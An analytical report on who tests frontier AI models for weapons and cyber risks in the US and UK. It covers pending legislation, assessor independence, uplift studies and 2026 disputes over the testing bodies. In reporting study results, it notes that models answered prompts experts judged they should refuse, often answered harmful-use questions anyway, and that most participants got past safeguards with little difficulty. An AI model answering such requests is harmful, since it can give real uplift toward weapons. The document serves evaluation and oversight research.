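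Budd wanted the NSA and the centre to work together, but the letter's main concern was who gets to see the results. Budd noted that under Trump's June order, the NSA's director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. Budd argued that open findings help later researchers and the private organisations that test models, and so help America compete.

This argument may persuade Republicans who don't share the critics' worries about intelligence agencies. But Budd asked for publication only "to the extent possible", which let the administration decide how much to publish. In November, ABC News reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader.

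### A founding law and a protected director

The Commerce Department set up the US centre, and a commerce secretary could close it as easily as one renamed it. The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363, 2026) would give it a basis in law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on 18 June with one Democrat and three other Republicans.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the version that went to committee, keeps the centre inside NIST. Companies could volunteer their models for classified or unclassified tests, including tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The director would have to consult the energy and defence secretaries and members of the intelligence community, but would not need their consent. The director could also send assessments directly to the National Security Council,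 and the commerce secretary would have to report the consultations to Congress every year.

These provisions would make it harder for an agency to take over the centre's work unnoticed. A law can also protect the range of tests. Committee members added standards for AI agents and a study of trends in AI systems that do AI research by themselves, neither of which is traditional work for a weapons laboratory. Another proposal would have added child safety assessments, but its sponsor withdrew it.

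The bill does much less to protect the centre from the government of the day. The commerce secretary would appoint the director through a deputy, and the director would have no fixed term or protection from dismissal. Publication would be optional. Companies would keep a good deal of influence, since the centre would need their consent to publish anything they supplied. The arrangement would expire after five years.

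Another weakness is that the bill would allow only $20 million a year, which Obernolte himself called "insufficient", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He proposed raising it to $100 million and removing a limit of 15 on specially paid technical experts, but withdrew both amendments to wait until the right numbers were clearer. A centre with so few experts would still have to accept much of what the agencies told it.

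The House Science Committee approved the bill, H.R. 9363, by 29 votes to 0 in late June. But Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that by 17 September the House had not taken up any of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer. Unless both chambers pass H.R. 9363 before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again. A broader draft that Obernolte wrote with the Democrat Lori Trahan would also have let the commerce secretary appoint the director, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

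A protected director would have a fixed term and could be dismissed only for misconduct or neglect. The post has not been secure. Chris Fall resigned as the centre's director in July 2026 after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). But American law makes protection difficult. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not prevent a president from dismissing the single head of a powerful consumer finance regulator. A centre that only tests and advises would have a better chance of keeping a protected director than one that could block a model's release, so Congress may have to choose between giving the centre that power and protecting its director.

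### Separating the threshold from the verdict

The NSA's director helps set the secret threshold for a covered frontier model and also applies it. The director could therefore change the threshold after seeing a model's results, and nobody outside would know.

Under Mingyan Liu's October 2026 proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, the defence department would choose assessors from government-funded research centres. The assessors would examine a model before cleared agencies made the final decision. Liu suggests four centres, including the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. The government already approves cloud computing services in a similar way. Under the FedRAMP programme, an outside assessor examines a service before an agency authorises it.

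The research centres' contracts restrict outside work, so the centres do not depend on AI developers for money, and Liu's proposal would protect the assessments quite well from developers. It would protect them much less from the security agencies, because the defence department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors. The Center for Communications and Computing has done codebreaking research for the NSA for decades. Its mathematicians could catch a technical error, but they might hesitate to accuse such an important customer of moving the threshold. The NSA would find it harder to ignore the assessors' reports if they also went to Congress's intelligence committees.

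Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for "trusted partners", the organisations that receive a covered model before its wider release. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA. Publishing the criteria would make it harder for officials to reward a friendly company with early access, but would not change how anyone tests the models.

For a more complete separation, a civilian body would set the threshold in public before the NSA ran any tests. The threshold could be, for instance, that a model takes over a defended network without human help in at least half of its attempts. The tasks could stay secret. H.R. 9363 would go part of the way by requiring the centre to publish a definition of the systems it covers, including the capabilities that make them important to national or economic security. The centre would write that definition in coordination with the Director of National Intelligence and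 others, so the intelligence agencies would still have a say, but everyone could see the result.

### Public summaries of secret tests

The civilian body could also publish a short summary of each classified test. It could state the model, the type of weapon, the number of attempts, the kinds of expert who marked the answers, and whether the model did better than its predecessor. If the model had a weakness that attackers could use, the body could delay publication until the developer had fixed it. The law would have to set a deadline so that the delay could not go on indefinitely.

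The agency that supplied the expertise would need to check the draft for secrets, which would also give it a chance to remove embarrassing findings. A rule could let the agency object only to the release of secrets, set a deadline for objections, and require the civilian body to publish the number of deletions. Britain could do this without new legislation by writing the rule into the UK institute's partnership with Dstl and publishing the terms.

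The law would also have to specify which figures a summary must include. A summary that counted the models that passed but left out those an agency had declined to test could be accurate but unhelpful, like the government's public report on software flaws.

Summaries would make it hard to suppress a finding quietly, because outsiders would know a test had taken place. They would not expose a test an agency had talked the civilian body out of running. To expose those, the body would have to publish a list of planned subjects at the start of the year and explain any it dropped.

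### Outside reviewers with clearances

A small panel of scientists with clearances could read the full record of a secret test and publish an opinion on whether the evidence supported the finding. JASON, a group of mostly university scientists that has advised the US government on secret subjects since 1960, is a good precedent. In 2006 it reviewed the nuclear weapons laboratories' work on how long the plutonium cores of warheads would last. Its public summary put the minimum life of most types at more than a hundred years, which weakened the argument for making large numbers of new cores soon.

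A panel like JASON can also lose its sponsor. In 2019 the Pentagon ended the contract that supported the group, and the NNSA had to step in to keep it going. A panel on AI tests would be safer if Congress funded it directly and gave its members fixed terms.

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill in September 2025 that calls for "classified, independent third-party assessments" to the extent feasible.

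Reviewers could catch careless work, biased selection of evidence or overstated conclusions. But they would usually start after the test was over and, with only 30 days of early access to a model, might start after its release. The agencies that own the secrets would also strongly influence who got a clearance, and could prefer reviewers they already knew.

### More than one source of expertise

A civilian body would depend less on any one partner's goodwill if it had at least two sources of expertise for each kind of weapon. For a chemistry test, for example, it could ask Dstl to write half the questions and university chemists to write the rest. Neither group could then stop the test by withdrawing, and if a model did much better on one half, the staff would have to find out why.

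The US centre already has a partner outside the agencies for some of this work. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a standard test that the company Scale developed to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. But Scale has earned much of its money preparing training data for AI developers, so using it as a second source of expertise could reduce the agencies' influence while increasing the industry's.

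A second source on nuclear weapons is harder to find. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore have long checked each other's weapon designs, and they could check each other's AI tests too. This would catch many honest mistakes, but both laboratories belong to the NNSA and would probably respond the same way to pressure from its leaders.

A civilian body also needs enough in-house expertise to choose between advisers who disagree. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposed a larger version of the US centre, with special hiring powers, competitive pay and separate divisions for evaluations, emergencies and research. The centre would coordinate formally with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence bodies but have its own specialists to weigh their advice.

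### Where the bills in Congress would put the testers

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three major plans to regulate frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The plans differ over who would do the testing. H.R. 9363 would create no regulator, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would put testing in a different department.

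| Proposal | Who would test the models | Place of the security agencies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | The US centre, inside Commerce | The centre must consult them |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators working inside AI companies | Commerce leads, not a security agency |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Commerce leads, not a security agency |
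| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Commerce leads, not a security agency |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | A programme in the Energy Department | The department that contains the NNSA leads |

Celeste Maloy, a Republican sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, praised it for bringing in "an outside set of eyes" to check the companies' work (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The evaluators would be part of the government, so they would be well placed to work with the weapons laboratories but would have little protection from a president who disliked their findings.

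Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Trahan's FRONTIER Act would rely on verifiers outside the government. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license and oversee these verifiers (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). A critic on the forum LessWrong argued in *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* that the bill did little to set up the office meant to carry it out.

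Private verifiers would be further from the security agencies, but not necessarily more independent of developers. The Institute for Security and Technology, reviewing an OpenAI plan that also relied on private assessors, noted that there were only about five frontier developers and thought government assessors could be faster and more independent. With so few possible customers, a verifier would have a strong financial reason to avoid losing one. Private verifiers would also struggle to test models for nuclear risks, because they would need cleared staff and the Energy Department's cooperation. Either of these bills could therefore leave that testing with the NNSA by default.

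The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would bring the testers closest to the weapons scientists. Developers could not release an advanced system until it met the safety criteria of an Energy Department programme, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The department is civilian, so the senators could reasonably call this civilian control, but it also runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. Its secretary would be responsible for both the laboratories that advised on a test and the programme that judged the result.

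Other lawmakers have proposed roles for departments besides those two. A bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a plan for a separate Department of Artificial Intelligence.

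A regulator in Commerce would not automatically take over the NSA's role under the June order. Unless the final law addressed that role, developers could face two sets of government tests, one of which would still use a secret threshold.

### Can a civilian body own a finding it cannot read?

Suppose the NNSA tests a new model and sends the US centre only a one-sentence finding that the model gives no significant help with a nuclear weapon. The centre publishes the finding under its own name. Its director can't explain to Congress how the NNSA reached this conclusion, and would not notice if the NNSA had asked the wrong questions. People who want the agencies in charge could fairly say that the centre had only added delay. Critics of the agencies would have the more serious complaint that the centre had put its civilian name on a finding it had not checked.

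Governments could give civilian staff clearances and a legal right to see the evidence. Congress did something similar in 1988 when it created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a small civilian body that checks safety at the nuclear weapons plants. The board chooses what to examine and publishes recommendations, which the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject. In 2018 the Energy Department issued an order limiting the board's access to information and staff, and Congress responded by strengthening the board's legal rights the next year. A testing body would need similar rights, and allies in Congress to defend them.

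Access alone would not give the staff a weapon designer's judgement, so the civilian body would still have to rely on NNSA experts for nuclear tests.

The civilian body could still check how consistently the experts judged, without reading the answers itself. Suppose it gives the same 100 answers to two laboratories, which mark them separately, and each calls 30 of them dangerous. If each laboratory picked its 30 at random, they would agree on about 58 answers (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58). Agreement on 88 would close about 71% of the gap between chance and perfect agreement (30 of 42 answers), which suggests that the laboratories are applying much the same standard. Agreement on 64 would close only 14% of it, and the civilian body should then refuse to publish a finding based on those marks.

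The civilian body could also hide the model's name from the markers, which seems to be what the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's call for "blind model evaluations" means. That would make it harder for an expert to favour a model that their agency wanted to use. The body could also test for bias by sending the same answers to different markers, telling some that they came from an American model and others that they came from a Chinese one. If the marks consistently differed with the label, the markers would be biased.

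None of these checks would reveal a danger that both laboratories had overlooked, or a subject their leaders had told them to avoid. On nuclear weapons, the civilian body could take responsibility for the procedure but only some responsibility for the conclusion, and it should name the NNSA as the source of the judgement. It could take much more responsibility for cyber tests, where its own staff can see whether a model broke into a network, and for the many biology tests that civilian scientists can mark.

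## Whether the expertise can be found outside the security agencies

A civilian body can take responsibility for a judgement only if it can find people able to make it. The supply of such people varies greatly by weapon. American law keeps nearly all nuclear weapon designers connected to the security agencies. In biology, however, a private research organisation has run a laboratory trial fifteen times the size of one run by a weapons laboratory.

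### Nuclear weapons

Many people outside the weapons programmes know something useful about nuclear weapons, though very few of them have worked on one. University physicists understand fission, reactor engineers handle nuclear materials, and export control specialists know what a smuggler would try to buy.

In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes this gap hard to close. Its definition of Restricted Data covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of the special materials they need, and the use of those materials to generate energy, except where the government has declassified the information. Much has been declassified, especially about reactors, and the Energy Department has published lists of declassification decisions going back to 1946. An uncleared physicist could use these lists to write test questions on open subjects. But a correct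 answer about weapon design might itself be Restricted Data, and anyone who passes it on with reason to believe it would harm the country can be imprisoned. The courts never settled how far these restrictions apply to people who work only from public sources, because the government dropped its case against *The Progressive*, and few universities would want to risk becoming the test case.

An experiment at the Livermore weapons laboratory suggests that outsiders can get further in designing a nuclear bomb than the secrecy around the subject implies. In 1964 the laboratory hired recent physics PhDs with no weapons experience and asked them to design a bomb from public sources. About three years later they had a design that the laboratory judged credible. They were in effect the control group for a nuclear uplift study, because they worked without an AI model. A capable model might help others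 do the same work faster. But it took a weapons laboratory to judge the design, and the physicists' work became secret.

International inspectors have also had difficulty finding weapons expertise outside the security agencies. When Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme at the end of 2003, the International Atomic Energy Agency had to examine a bomb design that Libya had bought. It relied on staff from nuclear-armed states, including people who had worked in those states' weapons programmes.

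Researchers outside the security agencies have nevertheless run some tests of AI models on nuclear questions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) uses 151 policy scenarios written by international relations experts. About half concern escalation in a crisis, and the rest cover arms control, proliferation and non-proliferation. The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons more often when advising some states than others. This result would be useful to a foreign ministry that planned to consult a model, but it is not evidence about whether the model would help someone build a bomb.

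*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that a private firm, Nemesys Insights, ran an uplift study with nearly 800 participants, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The firm placed the model below Amazon's risk threshold for nuclear weapons. The paper does not describe the nuclear tasks or the people who marked them, and does not mention Restricted Data. If nobody involved had access to Restricted Data, the markers could judge a participant's plan for obtaining material but might not recognise a correct but unfamiliar idea about the weapon itself.

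Nemesys found meaningful uplift for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The model improved the scientific and technical parts of participants' attack plans, and Amazon added filters and monitoring in response. Outside experts are better equipped to assess radiological weapons than nuclear ones, because hospitals, factories and safety regulators employ many people who work with radioactive sources, and most of what these people know is public.

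Testers without security clearances can check whether a model refuses plainly worded requests, whether it would help someone evade export controls, and how well it knows unclassified physics. Poor results in physics could once have been reassuring, since a model that fails undergraduate physics is unlikely to design a weapon, but frontier models are well past that stage. Uncleared testers cannot show that a strong model's ideas about weapon design are wrong, so the NNSA's red-teaming and the classifier it built with Anthropic have no real substitute outside the security agencies.

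### Chemical weapons

Chemistry is a much larger profession, and most of it is open. Drug and pesticide companies employ people highly skilled at planning a synthesis, making it work and purifying the product. Testing whether a model can help with those steps doesn't require a defence scientist.

The law restricts what chemists may make more than what they may know. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons but allows, under strict conditions, small amounts of the most dangerous chemicals for research, medicine and protection against such weapons. Few chemists outside defence laboratories have handled a nerve agent.

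Some of the exceptions work for or with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspectorate in The Hague. The OPCW sends samples to a network of approved laboratories. Several are military, but one is at the University of Helsinki. It limits most of its staff to about seven years, so experienced inspectors regularly need new jobs. An institute that wanted a chemical weapons specialist from outside its own country's defence ministry could look there first.

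Ordinary chemistry tests are easy enough to make. *Behind the ChemBench Paper* describes how a new university research group made writing and checking questions a daily team-building activity. The result was 2,786 questions and answers covering much of what chemistry students learn, according to UK Government BEIS's *ChemBench*, an entry in a British government library of AI tests. A high score shows that a model knows chemistry, but it doesn't show much about weapons.

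Tests of dangerous knowledge have a different weakness. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes WMDP, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions that includes 408 on chemistry. More than twenty universities, consultants and companies built it, and they removed sensitive information before publishing it. Nova 2.0 Lite later answered 71% of the chemistry questions correctly, where guessing would give about 25%. But the filtering that made WMDP safe to publish probably also removed the questions a weapons tester would most want to ask. *SciHazard* (2026) criticises such tests for measuring factual recall instead of realistic misuse. It adds that automated markers lack the scientific knowledge to tell a dangerous answer from one that only sounds dangerous.

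DualChem, which Scale AI published in October 2026, is the most serious public attempt so far to do better. Scale built it under a research agreement that it signed with the US centre in February 2025. Chemists, most of them with advanced degrees, wrote 600 questions about laboratory work such as designing molecules, planning syntheses and purifying products. Reviewers with doctorate-level expertise checked the questions. Each question could come from an honest researcher or from someone planning harm, so a model can't just screen for alarming words.

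*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that more than 30 frontier models answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average, and that the best reached about 67%. Scale also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, who scored about 32% by themselves and 48% with a model's help, slightly below the average for models alone. The models often recognised that a question could have a harmful use and answered it anyway. Their ratings of how serious the danger was agreed only weakly with the experts'.

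The 48% figure is hard to interpret as a weapons result. The participants already had chemistry degrees, so it is weak evidence about complete beginners, and Sehwag's summary does not give the number of participants. Some of the questions could also be hard for reasons unrelated to making a weapon.

DualChem does show how the work might be divided, though. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry as the subject. Experts from the US centre and elsewhere in government then advised on which kinds of question to include. Scale's chemists supplied the questions, which Scale keeps private so that developers can't train models on them. Government experts therefore shaped the test without having to write or mark it. Neither Sehwag nor FedScoop identifies the agencies of the experts from outside the centre, so outsiders can't tell whether a defence laboratory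 drew up the list of topics.

Chemical risks also get less attention than biological ones, and institutes often give both to one team, as the UK institute does. *It's time we took chem out of chem bio*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for treating them separately. Its author accepts in the comments that a pathogen can spread by itself, whereas the harm from most chemicals depends on how much someone releases. That is a fair reason to spend more on biology, but doing so leaves outside chemists with fewer tests to build on.

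### Biological weapons: written tests

Biologists publish most of what they know. Since 1985 American policy has left basic research unrestricted unless the government classifies it. Scientists need registration and background checks to work with the most dangerous pathogens, but universities and public health laboratories can meet these requirements, just as the army can. Many people outside the security agencies have therefore handled the organisms that a weapons programme might use, but few have handled nerve agents.

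Some of these scientists offered help early. In EBRC's *NIST AISI RFI* (2024), a group of engineering biologists answered the US AI Safety Institute's request for advice on chemical and biological models.

The best-known test from outside the security agencies is the Virology Capabilities Test, which virologists wrote and reviewed. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that it covers practical laboratory problems and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. A companion, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, focuses on organisms that biosecurity experts selected because they could be used as weapons.

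Expert virologists averaged only about 22% on the virology test, even with internet access. The scoring partly explains this. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a format in which a person must pick out every correct statement from a list of 4 to 10. Random guessing would get a four-statement question right 1 time in 16 and a ten-statement question right about 1 time in 1,000. By 2025 the best model had outscored 94% of the expert virologists on questions in their own specialities.

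Zhang and colleagues, from Scale and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, then measured how much models helped beginners on eight sets of biology problems. Some problems took up to 13 hours. Beginners with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using only the internet had scores on four of the sets, and beginners with models beat them on three. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted despite the models' safeguards.

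The study was small. Ten people without a science background did all the written and multiple-choice tests, and 47 with a science background did the programming tasks. Some participants had experience testing AI models. Still, the models alone often did better than the people using them, so a beginner more skilled at using the models could probably have got more help.

Private firms do similar work for developers. Two 2025 papers titled *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* come from the companies Nemesys and Frontier Design Group. One (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues) sets out a method for producing questions about biological threats, and the other (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues) uses a set of questions about bacteria.

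Nemesys had also tested Amazon's earlier model, Nova Premier, with 120 biology prompts. Three experts blind-scored each answer for accuracy, completeness and safety. The model answered 78 prompts directly, including 44 that the experts thought it should definitely have refused, and its direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy. Nemesys concluded that the model had a capability that was necessary but not sufficient to cross Amazon's threshold for biological threats. Amazon published this conclusion and judged the model safe to release. Nemesys had found a worrying capability without a security agency's help, but Amazon had hired it and set the threshold.

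### Biological weapons: laboratory trials

Someone who can answer questions about an experiment may be unable to carry it out. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments can control nuclear threats by controlling fissile material, whereas in biology a lack of skill is one of the main barriers. The researchers work at Los Alamos, so their study shows how a nuclear weapons laboratory runs tests in biology.

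Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory and asked them to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, a task that required no security clearance. Three of the five who could use both ChatGPT o1 and the internet succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about 26% of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which made the comparison less clear. The researchers called the study a pilot and recommended that future studies concentrate on how models help people, because few will be large enough for firm statistical conclusions.

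Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a much larger trial outside government from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks, using only harmless materials. Together the tasks represented the skills needed to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and their safety classifiers were off.

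Participants received safety training and a short course on using AI, but no laboratory instructions. They had to work out a method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

| Result | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
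| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, although the result for growing cells came close (P = 0.059). People with models also got further through the tasks, and a higher share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading a correct description.

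The trial was too small to rule out a worrying effect, because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they actually saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, from a 6.6% success rate to about 12%. A later analysis that combined all five tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so models may have slightly hindered people or helped them substantially. The models of late 2026 are also far more capable than those tested, so the trial is weak evidence of what they would do.

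Zhang and colleagues found that models improved beginners' performance fourfold on written tests, but most of that advantage disappeared in the laboratory trial, which used models of about the same age. An institute that relied on written tests, whether Dstl or a university wrote them, could badly overestimate how much a model helps a beginner.

No security agency ran or funded the trial, but it was not independent of AI developers. It was funded by the Frontier Model Forum (the developers' industry body), the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts had to authorise publication, and the Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on it. Hong and colleagues write that the funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct. The researchers had also registered their main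 measure of success beforehand, so they could not replace it unnoticed after seeing the results. These are good protections against a convenient result, though developers would have welcomed the finding of no significant uplift.

A security agency could have added advice on how closely the five tasks matched a real attempt. Outsiders have some knowledge of this too. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) draws on interviews with former Soviet and American weapons scientists to explain why their programmes struggled. But outsiders lack recent intelligence about who is trying to make biological weapons now.

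Agencies can do little to shorten such trials. This one lasted eight weeks, and its 153 participants spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory, averaging 37 four-hour sessions each. No tester could complete a trial like this in the 30 days of early access under Trump's June order.

### Cyberattacks

Companies employ many people who know how to attack and defend computers. ISC2, an association of security professionals, estimated in 2024 that about 5.5 million people worldwide worked in cybersecurity. Only a minority of them are paid to break into systems with the owners' permission, but an institute can hire them or their firms at short notice.

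The law restricts testing for cyberattacks less than testing for any other weapon. Britain and the United States both forbid breaking into computers without permission, but a tester who builds a network for a fictional company can give permission to break into everything on it.

Amazon's tests of Nova Premier show how testers can obtain correct answers without secret information. The company's own security staff checked whether the model could find flaws in old versions of open-source software. The developers had since fixed those flaws publicly, so the staff knew what there was to find. They also tried to get the model to write malware that would evade defences.

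Amazon tested Nova 2.0 Lite on practice networks from the company Hack The Box, including private ones whose solutions the model could not have seen in training. The staff first let the model work alone, then gave it hints where it had failed, and finally had a person work alongside it. They saw a marginal improvement in cloud security, within 10% of the human baseline, and judged overall that the model did not cross Amazon's threshold. The tests were independent of intelligence agencies, but Amazon was testing its own product. A government institute could use the same methods without that conflict of interest. The UK institute's Zero Energy test came fairly close to this, though NCSC had some part in it.

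The case for using an intelligence agency therefore depends on its access to information that others lack. An agency may know about flaws that nobody has published, or how well a military network can resist an attack. It may also know what a foreign spy service can already do, which a tester needs to know to judge how much a new model would add. But some of this knowledge exists outside the agencies too. In 2013 the American security company Mandiant published a detailed report that traced years of commercial spying to a unit of the Chinese army.

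An institute does not need any of these secrets to see whether a model has taken over a test network. They matter more when a government decides how to respond to the result, so the institute could run the test itself and consult the agency afterwards.

### Outside testers with agency backgrounds

Experts hired from outside the agencies may still have ties to them, and a private cyber tester may well have learned the trade in an intelligence service. Kevin Mandia, who founded the cybersecurity company Mandiant, had been a computer security officer in the US Air Force, and many founders of Israeli security companies served in Unit 8200, the country's signals intelligence unit.

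Weapons specialists can also be found outside the security agencies. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier framework by Ian Stewart of the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an academic institute in California. Stewart previously worked for the UK Ministry of Defence. The virologist Jens Kuhn, a member of the advisory board for Active Site's trial, had done research at Vector, a Siberian laboratory that once belonged to the Soviet biological weapons programme. He worked there after the programme had ended, so he did not gain experience of making weapons there.

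Former staff no longer depend on an agency for their salary or promotion, which makes them freer than a scientist on loan from Dstl. But Americans who had access to the most sensitive intelligence usually have a lifelong duty to submit writing on related subjects for review before they publish it. A former NSA officer who tests models for a private company might need the NSA's approval for part of a report.

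Contractors can depend on the agencies as customers. Signature Science advertises laboratory studies of how much AI models help people with biological and chemical tasks on its *National Security* page. A firm that sells such work to a civilian institute and other services to defence agencies would have a reason to keep both happy. An institute could deal with much of this by asking outside testers to declare their past employers, current contracts and any duty to submit their work for review.

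### How far each field depends on the agencies

| Weapon | Expertise outside | Main legal barrier | Testing without an agency in charge | Dependence on agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Physics, materials, policy | Restricted Data | Policy scenarios; Amazon's uplift study | Almost total for weapon design, modest for materials |
| Chemical | Universities, industry, former OPCW inspectors | Limits on making and handling agents | DualChem, with government advice | Moderate |
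| Biological | Universities, public health, private firms | Controls on dangerous pathogens | Virology tests; Active Site's trial | Low for most tests, higher for judging real threats |
| Cyber | A large private profession | Permission to attack a system | Amazon's tests on practice networks | Low for testing, higher for interpreting results |

The chemical rating is the least certain, because nobody has published a comparison of questions written by defence scientists with questions written by industrial chemists. If the two sets gave similar results, the rating should fall to low. An institute could run this comparison fairly cheaply, since DualChem already supplies one of the sets.

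For biology, funding is a bigger obstacle than knowledge. Scientists outside the security agencies have shown that they can run demanding tests, but AI developers or their industry body have paid for much of the work. An institute that used these scientists to reduce its dependence on Dstl would need to pay them itself. Otherwise, it would replace the influence of a defence ministry with that of the companies whose models it tests.

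## Whether security interests changed US model testing in 2026

A government can rely on its security agencies even where outsiders could do the work, and in 2026 the United States moved much of its model testing closer to them. That year's events can therefore help show whether the critics were right to fear that a security agency would, for its own purposes, change which models the testers examined, what they concluded or what they published. Presidents and cabinet members can interfere in the same ways for political reasons or out of anger at a company, and outsiders may struggle to tell the two kinds of interference apart. The difference matters for reform, because taking the tests away from the NSA would not stop the White House from suppressing a report.

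### The ban on Anthropic and the nuclear tests

The first upheaval of 2026 began as a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. In July 2025 the Pentagon had given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI deals worth up to $200 million each for military uses of AI. Early in 2026 it demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that fire without human involvement. Salem (2026) reports in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the two sides also argued about a hypothetical nuclear attack in which the military might want Claude's help to shoot down a missile.

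On 27 February, about an hour before the Pentagon's deadline, Trump told federal agencies to "immediately cease" working with Anthropic's technology, but allowed six months to phase it out. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared the company a "supply chain risk" and told military contractors to stop doing business with it.

The order reached the NNSA through the Energy Department. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem's newsletter that the department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology. NNSA staff red-team a copy of Claude, so on a strict reading of the order they would have had to stop. Anthropic could have kept running its nuclear classifier, but without NNSA experts to update the list of indicators or check the labels.

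Later events leave it uncertain whether the review ended the tests. By April the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview despite the ban. That month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, met the White House chief of staff and the treasury secretary, and Axios reported that the next talks would probably cover how departments other than the Pentagon could work with the model. Those departments include the Energy Department. In May The Philadelphia Inquirer carried a report on a new classified contract that left out the demand for "any lawful use" and barred use of the model on Americans' data. Defense One reported that a federal judge had temporarily blocked parts of the government's action against the company.

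If the spy agencies could get round the ban, the NNSA probably could too. A summary in Anthropic's system card that May lists no nuclear-related tests, which is the main evidence that the NNSA did not, but it is weak. The NNSA may also have turned to other developers, as the US centre's agreements of that month would allow.

Critics had feared that an agency that wanted to use a model would judge it too kindly. The ban bears out that fear in an unexpected way, because the Pentagon wanted to use a model, fell out with its supplier over the terms, and so put at risk a safety test run by another department. The NNSA had no visible part in the dispute and stood to lose from it. Hegseth argued that the armed forces needed Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose, and Trump argued that no company should dictate how the military fights. Both arguments concern how the government buys AI, not whether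 the nuclear tests were worth doing.

### A dismissal in April and new agreements in May

ABC News reported that the US centre, then called CAISI, got a new director in April who lost the job within days. Chris Fall took over and stayed for about three months. Such a quick dismissal can hardly have been based on the director's results, and any successor could see that the post offered little protection. The dismissal is evidence of political control, since the security agencies neither appoint nor dismiss the centre's director.

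The White House gained influence over the centre in the same month. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the commerce secretary had offered in April to let Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Cairncross, the national cyber director, help manage it.

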